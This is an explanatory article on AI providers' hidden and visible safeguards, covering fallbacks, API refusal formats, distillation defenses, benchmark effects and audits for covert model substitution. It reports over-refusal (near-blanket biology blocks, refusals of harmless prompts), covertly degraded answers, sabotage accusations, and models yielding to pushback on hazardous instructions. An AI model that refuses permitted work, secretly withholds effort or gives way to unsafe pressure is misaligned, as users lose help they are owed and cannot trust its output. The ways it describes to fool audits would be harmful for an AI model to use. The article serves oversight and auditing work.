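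Another risk is that a hidden safeguard grows without anyone noticing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* warns that users might see a general decline in quality but couldn't tell whether the provider had widened the safeguard or the model had become worse. There's no evidence that Anthropic widened the safeguard during the few days it was hidden. Anthropic did later extend the visible version to Opus 5.5, which has similar classifiers for frontier AI development, although Opus 5 does not, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A flagged user of the Claude app sees a notice and can object to the expansion. If Anthropic had kept the safeguard hidden when extending it, a user moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 might have lost some help without finding out.

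Visible safeguards can expand too, and Anthropic's were very broad at launch. But the complaints gave the company a reason to narrow them, and it has since done so for biology. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic now also allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### Hidden defenses against distillation

A hidden defense may be more useful against distillation. A lab that trains a model on another model's answers needs many of them, and if the provider secretly degrades those answers, the lab may not find out until after training. If the provider blocks the lab openly, the lab can switch accounts the same day.

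Google has said that it uses similar defenses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 12, 2026) mentions "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance", where the student is the model that learns from another model's answers. It also describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Gemini normally only summarizes. Google's systems recognized the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

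Google's report doesn't establish whether the company alters Gemini's answers, though some forum users have claimed that it secretly downgrades them to poison rivals' training data. Google also doesn't explain how its defenses work or whether it notifies the people affected. A defense can make a student model worse without making any answer worse. For example, a summary of Gemini's reasoning may serve a customer well while giving a student model less to imitate.

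Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Like Google, it didn't describe the method or say whether affected users would know.

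The campaigns show why a provider might want to hide such a defense. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An adversary that adapts this fast would use a visible block to work out how to get around the defense.

A hidden defense could also affect the wrong people. The 16 million exchanges average only about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and it looks suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from coordinated accounts. One proxy network that resold access to Claude mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. If Anthropic had quietly weakened every answer sent through that network, some of those customers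 would have received bad answers too.

Anthropic made its distillation safeguards on Fable 5 visible, and on Opus 5 and 5.5 it blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The company may also still use hidden countermeasures, since it hasn't said what happened to the ones it was developing in February.

### When hiding is most likely to help

A hidden safeguard has the best chance of working when the provider has identified the adversary by more than the wording of a request. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through technical data attached to their requests. Weakening answers for those accounts would have been much less likely to affect the wrong users than weakening answers on a whole subject, as the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 did. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later said this safeguard was aimed mainly at foreign adversaries, but an American graduate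 student working on distributed training could also have triggered it.

The case for hiding a safeguard is also stronger if the provider needs the secret for only a short time. Forums that shadowban spammers gain time until the spammers notice, and a provider could similarly use a hidden safeguard while it builds a sturdier visible one. The longer the hidden version runs, the more answers an adversary can compare and the more uncorrected mistakes accumulate. Those mistakes also need to do little harm. If a user is wrongly flagged as a distiller, a bland answer to their 90,000th practice question harms almost nobody, but a bad security review or a misleading answer about a drug could do serious damage.

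Even under these conditions, the size of the benefit is unknown. Anthropic's statement gives no figures for how much longer a hidden safeguard would resist probing or how many false positives it would avoid. To measure both, a provider could give two teams of testers the same classifier, with visible blocks for one team and hidden weakening for the other, and count how many requests each team needed to get full-strength help. It could then make the visible version block more requests until both versions were equally hard to beat, and compare how many harmless requests each one flagged.

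## How do visible refusals and fallbacks work, and what do they cost?

When Anthropic stopped hiding its safeguard on frontier AI development, it already had a visible alternative, which Fable 5 used for cybersecurity and biology. In that design, a classifier flags the request, Fable 5 stops, and the next step depends on how the person accessed the model.

When a classifier flags a message in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's help page, the model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back, but the flagged message is still in the transcript and may trigger the classifier again, so the page suggests editing it first. Users can also turn off automatic switching, which ChatGPT's safety router doesn't allow. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or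 picks another model.

By default, the API returns a refusal without trying a substitute model. The response contains a one-sentence explanation and one of five categories: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction` or `general_harms`. Developers who would rather have an answer can add a `fallbacks` setting to the request. They can let Anthropic choose the substitute or name up to three models, which the API tries in order. The response then lists the model and tokens used for each attempt.

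The revised system card also says that on some interfaces the fallback is automatic and developers can't configure it, but Anthropic sends their software a "session event" each time a fallback happens.

Anthropic seems to have kept this design for its newest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. In late November, two weeks after that launch, the API documentation still named only Fable 5 and 5.1, but the same fields probably apply to 5.2.

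### How a developer can miss a visible refusal

An API refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, so monitoring software that counts errors won't detect it. If the company behind the coding assistant in the earlier example hasn't planned for refusals, the woman with the damaged image files may get a blank reply.

Fallbacks can also cause problems. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, Fable 5's name appears at the start of the message and the substitute's name appears later, so a log that records only the first name will be wrong. Coding agents often hand parts of a job to helper agents, and the `fallbacks` setting doesn't carry over to the helpers' requests. If the substitute is overloaded, the developer still gets the refusal.

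For about an hour after a fallback, the API tries to send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute model, here Opus, which avoids paying for a refusal each time. Those responses name the model that answered, but they don't contain the block that marks a handoff, because Fable 5 never received the request. An app that shows a notice only when it finds that block would tell the user about the first switch but not about Opus's later answers, so most of the substitution would be covert.

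A refusal can also be hard to act on. The `reasoning_extraction` category covers requests for the model's private reasoning, which a rival could use for distillation. But many ordinary applications prompt a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, and Anthropic warns that this can trigger the classifier too. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for this category, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt.

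The handoff can also cost money. Anthropic caches long conversations so that the model doesn't have to process them from scratch each time, but each model needs its own cache, so switching models can mean paying to fill a second one. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this cost. Developers who write their own retries must claim the refund within five minutes.

### The same fields at other companies

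Other large providers also report blocks, but in different formats, which the table compares. The entries for Google and Microsoft Azure, and OpenAI's entry for a stopped answer, describe the APIs as of 2025.

| Provider | When it blocks the prompt | When it stops the answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `stop_reason: "refusal"`, no text | `stop_reason: "refusal"`, partial text | One of five categories, or none |
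| OpenAI | For GPT-6 Cyber, an error with the code `cyber_policy` | `finish_reason: "content_filter"` | The policy area in the error code; none for a stopped answer |
| Google | A `blockReason` field | `finishReason: "SAFETY"` | Ratings for each type of harm |
| Microsoft Azure | HTTP error 400, code `content_filter` | `finish_reason: "content_filter"` | Severity ratings for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm |

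Ordinary monitoring catches the error Azure returns for a blocked prompt, so it is hard to overlook. Google and Azure give more detail about how harmful the text looked, which helps developers see whether a request was near the limit but also helps people trying to get past the filter. OpenAI reports the model's own refusals in a separate `refusal` field, so developers can distinguish them from filter blocks.

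Software that works with several providers has to translate between these formats. Inspect, the testing tool of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a refusal by Fable 5 as `content_filter`, the value that OpenAI and Azure use.

### What a fallback costs on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Agentpedia lists the scores from Anthropic's system card: 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so apart from chance, the safeguards should account for the 3.7-point difference between them. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier stopped the model partway and Opus 4.8 took over.

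The obvious guess is that Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 in the trials it finished, and as well as Opus 4.8 in the others. Its score would then be

$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9.$$

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Using a slightly weaker model in a fifth of the trials therefore explains only 1.1 of the 3.7 points.

We can work out how badly the interrupted trials must have gone. If the two versions did equally well whenever no classifier stepped in, the whole gap comes from the interrupted fifth, where Fable 5 and its substitute must have trailed Mythos 5 by

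$$\frac{3.7}{0.209} \approx 17.7 \text{ points}.$$

Opus 4.8 normally trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points, but it may be unusually weak at the kind of task the classifiers flag. If it trailed by 17.7 points on those tasks and by 2.0 on the rest, its overall score would match the published one, and the handoff itself would have caused no loss of its own. This is plausible because the cybersecurity classifiers flag work at which Mythos 5 is far ahead.

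Alternatively, Opus 4.8 may trail Fable 5 by about 5.3 points on everything, and switching models mid-task may lower the score by another 12.4 points. This is also plausible, because Opus 4.8 has to continue a half-finished task, and when the API passes on a partial answer, it includes the text but not Fable 5's reasoning.

The published totals fit both explanations equally well, and chance may account for some of the gap. Version 2.0 of the benchmark had 89 tasks. If version 2.1 has about as many, five trials of each make roughly 450 trials, and a score near 85% could easily shift by a point or two on a rerun. Anthropic could mostly settle which explanation is right by publishing the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, each run alone, on the tasks that triggered a classifier.

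The gap remained in the next version. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and that Anthropic, in a footnote, attributed the difference to its cybersecurity safeguards. According to paddo, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The article also reports that in Anthropic's own tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack happened while the fallback model was running, so a safeguard against one kind of misuse had switched the conversation to a model that was easier to attack.

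### One point or almost 39

On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The 37.62-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the classifiers blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. They blocked at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly by itself.

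Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the whole test, according to a reader's list of scores from Anthropic's system card. Fable 5 plausibly did equally well on the questions it was allowed to answer. If so, the classifiers blocked about 41% of the test, and Opus 4.8 got about 92% of the blocked questions right.

The same classifiers therefore lower a developer's score by about one point with the fallback on, and by almost 39 points with the API's default setting. The first figure is rough, since Anthropic and Vals AI may have run the test differently. If Anthropic had substituted Opus 4.8 silently, Vals AI would have had only the 93.18% score and would have credited all of it to Fable 5.

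Science questions were an extreme case. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which collects the outside tests, reports that across the whole Vals Index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis, another tester, found that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. It counted those answers toward Fable 5's score and ranked Fable 5 first.

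The results were worse on Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks with checkable outcomes. Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took part. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, below the 24.0% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because with 35% of tasks diverted the combined rate should be about 21.0%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

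The testers also had to search the logs for each switch between models, because Claude Code recorded it in a separate log event and not in the answer. A tester who saved only the answers would have mixed together output from two models.

### More false alarms

When Anthropic made the safeguard on frontier AI development visible, it predicted an increase in false positives, but it has published no figures on the size of that increase. The best-known complaints are slightly older and concern the safeguards that were visible from the start.

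Anthropic said in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests" but would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. But Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report about Fable 5 in Claude Code. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, his sessions switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn almost every time, including one in which the only input was "hello!" The day after the launch, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that other customers were also getting refusals to harmless questions.

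The greeting itself probably didn't trigger a classifier. Claude Code also sends the model text that the user doesn't type, such as its own instructions, and something in that text may have triggered it. But Famulare's report does show that an average is a poor guide to what an individual customer will experience, since a rate below 5% across all sessions is compatible with a rate near 100% for one disease researcher.

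Anthropic later wrote that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. The decision mainly disadvantaged biologists, while programmers and accountants got the model sooner.

Programmers were affected in July, when Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic had said would flag more routine coding. Users complained that the model had become dumber. According to paddo, an outside tester showed within a day that the model was unchanged and that Opus 4.8 was answering the hardest tasks. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports a drop of about 10 points since June on one benchmark, with the largest drop on tasks about monitoring software. That's a single result from a brief news summary,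 but it is consistent with Anthropic's warning.

The safeguards have improved since then. Besides the biology update in August, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

### How people react to a refusal

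In *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (2024), Wester and colleagues compared how people react to four styles of refusal. One study covered requests a model is technically unable to fulfill, and the other covered requests its rules forbid. Participants found a plain refusal with no reason the most frustrating, least useful and least appropriate. They generally liked refusals that directed them to something else the model could do.

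In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 480 people each judge eight pairs of queries and responses, for a total of 3,840. The study varied the style of the response and the motive behind the query. Style strongly affected how people felt about the response, while motive had almost no effect. The best alternative to full help was partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out the details someone could act on. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

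The same researchers examined responses from nine leading models and found that they rarely complied partially by default. Training may explain this. Developers often use reward models, programs that score answers during training, and the six that Zheng and colleagues tested scored partial compliance lower than people's reactions would justify.

Neither study tested a fallback notice, so they are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's design. Like the responses people preferred, a fallback gives the user something useful. The API's default refusal is closer to the plain refusal that Wester's participants disliked, especially when the category and explanation are empty. The participants were also rating responses for a researcher, while someone who needs working code by the end of the day might care less about tone and more about whether the answer is complete.

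### Partial help in place of a refusal

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial help. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. This works badly when the answer has both harmless and harmful uses. A festival organizer or someone building a bomb could ask how much electrical current is needed to set off a firework, and the model can't tell which of them is asking.

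Safe-completion training rewards the model based on its answer rather than the user's presumed intent. The model loses reward for unsafe content, with larger penalties for more dangerous content. Among safe answers, more helpful ones earn more reward, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers a safer alternative can count as helpful. OpenAI found that this method made GPT-5 both safer and more helpful than refusal-based training did, with the biggest safety gains on questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. The mistakes the model still made were less serious.

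In OpenAI's firework example, the older model o3 gave the technical details. GPT-5 said it couldn't provide them and gave general guidance instead. A festival organizer who gets this answer knows something is missing and can ask a licensed professional.

However, the method doesn't guarantee such a statement, and without one, partial help looks like an ordinary answer. Suppose the woman with the damaged image files asks GPT-5 why her program crashes. The model might explain how to check a file's size before opening it and add that it won't describe how to build a file that triggers the crash, which makes the intervention overt. If it gives the same advice without adding that, she may think she has received all the help the model can give.

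Partial compliance was popular in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but that doesn't show whether partial answers need a sentence stating what they omit. People may like partial help because it is useful, or partly because they don't notice what's missing. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same partial answer with and without that sentence, then asking them to finish a task that depends on the missing part.

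## Can users and developers detect a hidden intervention?

Outsiders detected several of the interventions described so far because the provider's own software revealed them, through a model name in a log or a finish-reason field in the network traffic. If the provider leaves every field at its ordinary value, users have only the answers as evidence, and many then ask the model what happened.

### Why asking the model proves little

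A model can report only the information it receives, so it can't reveal the original version of a rewritten prompt or the decisions of an output filter. Added instructions are easier to uncover by asking, because the model reads them as text and may repeat them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) contrasts them with steering vectors and with direct changes to the probabilities of individual words. Neither of these adds text for the model to read, so even clever questions can't extract them.

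Asking a model for its name may not reveal a silent substitution either. The answer comes from the model's training or its system prompt, and the provider can write the selected model's name into the substitute's system prompt. The substitute would then give the wrong name.

Models also tend to agree with accusations. In late November 2026, several users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning projects. One of them, startup founder Pietro Schirano, said Claude would admit that "it was a mistake" when confronted but wouldn't explain itself, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Anthropic replied that Claude makes mistakes but that it hadn't trained Claude to sabotage anything.

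*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) argues that such confessions aren't evidence, because a model will almost always apologize to an unhappy user, even if it made a good choice. Breunig suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after the model has done great work, to see whether it confesses just as readily.

Indirect evidence suggests that some models give way to pressure more easily than others. In *SayDo* (2026), researchers gave models hazardous instructions and pushed back when a model declined. In the tests where models controlled a robot step by step, Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed the original instruction in 2 of 220 episodes and gave way after pushback in another 54. OpenAI's GPT models never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pushback. This gap suggests that a confession of sabotage may be weaker evidence from some models than from others, although the tests measured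 whether models carried out dangerous instructions, not whether they confessed.

Backing down can also be the right response. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports tests in which small models answered multiple-choice questions and were then challenged without being given new information. In most settings, models with enough room to reason corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. An apology may therefore be an accurate admission of an ordinary mistake, and it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

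Asking the model is still a reasonable way to look for leads. Breunig notes that this often brings up forgotten context from hundreds of lines earlier, which the developer can then check directly.

### How a statistical audit works

A statistical audit looks for a pattern across many answers instead of relying on the model's description of itself. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a method for this. The auditor sends each prompt in a set to both the API and a reference, such as a copy of the genuine model on the auditor's own computer. The auditor repeats each prompt several times because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary.

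The test compares answers position by position. For example, "The bank was founded in 1972" and "The bank was established in 1972" match in five of six words. Let $s_A$ be the average similarity between two answers from the API, $s_R$ between two answers from the reference, and $s_{AR}$ between one answer from each. The distance between the two sources is then

$$D = s_A + s_R - 2s_{AR}.$$

If the API is serving the genuine model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble one another, and $D$ is close to zero.

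Chance alone will usually make $D$ differ a little from zero. To see whether a result is unusual, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate $D$, repeating this many times. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, chance would produce such a result about 1.2% of the time. Auditors usually report a difference if this figure is below 5%.

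An honest API will therefore fail about one audit in 20. If 20 people each test it once, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The person who gets the false alarm is the most likely to post about it, which is one reason to be careful with dramatic comparisons on social media.

The test by Gao and colleagues typically detected a modified model 77.4% of the time, using 25 prompts and ten answers to each. The modifications included lower numerical precision and watermarks, which are statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and some differed from those weights more than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

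When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, the test also detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. A provider that served a specially trained model to everyone would therefore risk detection even by an auditor whose prompts were unrelated to the training. A safeguard that modifies the model only for flagged requests, as the one in Fable 5 did, avoids this risk.

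Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies it to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. But according to the paper, a pass doesn't certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the answers the auditor collected.

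### When the provider changes only some answers

A provider can weaken these tests by mixing genuine answers with substituted ones, which dilutes the difference the tests look for. Cai and colleagues found that when a provider does this, tests using only the text could still detect some kinds of substitution but not others. Tests that used the probabilities the model had assigned to each word gave stronger evidence, but many APIs don't return those probabilities.

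A provider might also recognize an audit and have the genuine model answer it. Repeated prompts make an audit easy to spot, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that sends each prompt to the API only once. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt from a genuine copy of the model, scores all the answers, and checks where the API's answer ranks. If the API serves the same model, every rank should be equally likely, so too many API answers near one end of the ranking suggest a different model.

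*API-TAIL* (October 2026) specifically addresses partial substitution. The auditor calculates how improbable each answer is under a local copy of the claimed model. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. These settings shift all the answers together, so the auditor adjusts for a common shift, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations less probable than expected. In a batch of 200 answers, the limit for this count is between five and eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

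The method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 honest endpoints tested. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The researchers adjusted the two older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and in a comparison on short answers those tests caught none of the 10% substitutions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes of computing.

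The table gives the share of substitutions that audits of 200 requests caught in five of the settings.

| Claimed model and length of answers | Model that wrote some of the answers | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, long | A sibling, Gemma-4-26B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | An unrelated model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56% | 100% | 100% |
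| Qwen3.8-27B, long | The previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | The previous release, from an outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | The previous release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

An older release of the model the provider claimed to serve was the hardest substitute to detect. Older releases are also a natural choice for safety routing. OpenAI, for example, rerouted flagged programmers' requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2.

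A more basic limitation of the rank test and *API-TAIL* is that the auditor needs the genuine model's weights. Outsiders have these for Qwen and Gemma but not for Claude or GPT. For a closed model, the auditor can use the API's earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. The auditor can then detect a change, but not a safeguard that was present from the first day.

### How many requests would an audit need?

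These tests look for any difference in wording. A user who wants to know whether the answers got worse may need more data. Suppose a coding model solves 60% of a certain kind of problem at full strength and 50% when a safeguard weakens it. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and the number of trials needed in each group is about

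$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times 0.4+0.5\times 0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 384.$$

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the auditor needs about 390 trials in each group, or 780 in all. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials, so telling 60% from 55% takes about 1,530 per group. A developer who sees a model fail at five of its last eight tasks therefore learns very little about whether the model got worse.

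This calculation assumes that the safeguard weakens every answer in the second group. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. If an auditor sends 1,000 ordinary requests, and each independently has a 0.03% chance of being affected, the chance that the sample contains even one affected request is

$$1-(1-0.0003)^{1000} \approx 26\%.$$

If an intervention weakens about 0.03% of answers in ordinary traffic, a batch of 200 requests, the size that worked well in *API-TAIL*, would contain an average of 0.06 affected answers. An auditor would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and a single weakened answer would look like an ordinary mistake. Collecting 390 affected answers would take about 1.3 million requests, and the auditor still wouldn't know which 390 they were.

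### Testing the suspected subject

An auditor needs far fewer requests if they send only those the safeguard is likely to flag. For Fable 5, these would have been questions about training infrastructure or chip design. If the detector flagged nearly all of them, 390 answers might have been enough to reveal a ten-point loss.

However, the auditor would also need 390 answers from an untouched reference model. The ideal reference is Fable 5 answering the same questions with the safeguard turned off, which only Anthropic could arrange. Another company's model might be better or worse at chip design for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Vetted partners had access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model, but that access would have helped only if Mythos 5 ran without the hidden safeguard.

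Another option is to keep the model and task the same and change only how the prompt describes the work. Du (2026) tried this in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* after the sabotage accusations in November. Du asked Claude Code to rewrite parts of AI programs so that they ran faster on a graphics chip. One version of the prompt gave only the task, a second added that the code would become training data for a new model, and a third included both of these and added that no human would review it. An attempt succeeded only if the code compiled, gave correct results on new inputs and ran faster than the original. Claude's own report of its work did not affect the score, as Zafar (2026) points out in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*.

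In the first experiment, Claude's success rate fell from 92% with the plain prompt to 69% with the full description, according to figures quoted in らぼまる's Japanese news article *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026). When Du repeated the experiment on 36 other programs, the gap shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better, which is too wide to establish any loss.

Du's 20-minute time limit may explain part of the original gap, since Zafar reports that it affected the versions of the prompt unevenly. Claude worked longer when the prompt said its code would become unreviewed training data, so more of those sessions may have run out of time. With a 60-minute limit, roughly nine in ten attempts succeeded under every version, although attempts under the unreviewed-data version still took 25% longer. In all 162 sessions of a second task, Claude fixed a bug that Du had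 planted in a training program.

These results count against the claim that Claude does worse work when it learns that its code will train another model. They are weaker evidence against a hidden safeguard, because a detector triggered by the task itself would weaken the answers under every description, and the comparison would not show it. The comparison could also suggest an intervention where there is none, because a description can change the model's behavior without any action by the provider. Du suggests that Claude may have spent the extra time checking its work.

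A clear drop in a benchmark score can have causes other than a hidden intervention. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the setup of the computers running a coding test can shift scores by more than the few points that often separate leading models. An auditor should therefore test both groups being compared on the same setup, at about the same time and in random order.

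### Why a difference doesn't reveal its cause

Camargo argues that even if an auditor does all this well and shows that a model gives weak advice about one subject, the auditor can't tell from the answers what causes the weakness. The cause might be the model's training, a hidden instruction or a change the provider makes while the model runs.

Suppose the original model recommends a good fix for a bug 70% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time, but an auditor observes 40% and 60%. A provider could produce this result while the model runs by multiplying the first probability by 4/7 and the second by 2. It could also train a new model that recommends the good fix 40% of the time and serve it unchanged. The two systems would give the same answers with the same frequencies.

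This works for any pattern of answers that the original model could have produced. If the original probability of a word $w$ is $P(w)$ and the observed probability is $Q(w)$, the provider needs only to multiply by their ratio:

$$P(w)\times\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w).$$

Collecting more answers doesn't help, because it only makes the auditor's estimate of $Q$ more precise. Camargo calls this the "Inference Attribution Problem", where inference means running a trained model to produce an answer.

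In the launch post for Claude Fable 5.2, which Breunig quotes, Anthropic said that during training it had limited the model's progress on some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimizing code for AI chips. Fable 5.2 performs these tasks about as well as the older Opus 5.5. Anthropic also said that it doesn't alter related abilities, such as ordinary machine learning research, while serving the model, and that a few topics trigger a visible fallback to Opus 5. Breunig found that Fable 5.2 scores below the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on benchmarks of AI development. These scores fit Anthropic's explanation, but a hidden safeguard could also have produced them.

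Camargo doesn't claim that any major provider secretly steers its models for political or commercial purposes. The result applies only to people who see just the answers. Someone with word probabilities, response times or access to the provider's code could rule out some explanations.

### Attestation, outside audits and guarantees

Camargo and Forethought both propose ways to get assurance from inside the provider's system. Camargo's main proposal is *attestation*, in which hardware provides evidence of which software it is running. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's operator can't secretly alter. The chip computes a hash of the software it loads there and signs the hash with a secret key. The user's software then checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one.

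Camargo suggests a signed record of the form

$$R = \text{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\,H(\mathcal{I}),\,H(\mathcal{S}),\,H(C),\,t\big),$$

where $K$ is the signing key and $H$ is a hash. The record covers the model's weights $\theta$, the rules $\mathcal{I}$ for changing its behavior as it runs, the settings $\mathcal{S}$ for choosing words, the serving code $C$ and the time $t$. If a provider silently substituted another model, the hash of the weights would no longer match.

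A matching record shows that the declared software ran, not that it treats users well. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 could have passed attestation, because its code would have been part of the declared rules, and a hash doesn't reveal what the rules contain. The record also covers only what runs in the protected area. A program outside it could still rewrite a prompt on the way in or cut the answer on the way out. Outsiders can't impose attestation by themselves, because the provider has to build it into its service.

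An outside auditor with access to the code and the request logs could learn what the hash doesn't reveal. The auditor could read the rules, find every flagged request and run those requests with the safeguard on and off. It would then matter much less that the safeguard rarely activates, since the auditor wouldn't have to find affected requests by sending random ones. The audit could measure how much worse the safeguard made the answers and how many flags were mistaken.

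An audit covers the system only as it was on the day of the audit, and the provider could change it afterward. Camargo's proposal addresses this by combining audits with attestation. Auditors review a particular version, the provider records every later change in a signed log, and attestation lets users check that the reviewed version is still running. Users still have to trust the auditor's judgment, and people who sent private requests may not want a third party reading them.

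Forethought proposes commitments that companies could make without new hardware. Many companies already publish a document describing how their models should behave. Under Claude's constitution, for example, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Fable 5's hidden safeguard worked against that rule while its text stayed the same, because the rule described only the model and the safeguard acted on the system around it. Forethought wants companies to apply such rules to the whole system, or to publish a separate "system spec".

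It also suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a violation would then have a clear reason to report it publicly. Users still couldn't determine from the pledge whether a particular answer had been altered, and the protection depends on an employee noticing the violation and being willing to speak. Only a few engineers might know about a change aimed at a small number of users. Forethought describes the protection as "rather weak" and expects outside verification to replace it eventually.

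A pledge to avoid "undisclosed" interventions might not have ruled out the Fable 5 safeguard, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its system card. Forethought tries to address this by requiring prominent disclosure. Under a stronger pledge, the provider would give notice every time it intervenes.

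## What do developers lose when behavior changes without notice?

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant in the earlier example also runs an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to finish a longer job. The agent reads a bug report, finds the relevant code, writes a fix, runs the tests and passes the result to an engineer. A typical job takes ten calls to Claude Fable 5. The agent finishes 45 of 50 jobs on Monday but only 33 of 50 on Thursday, and as far as anyone at the company knows, nobody has changed anything.

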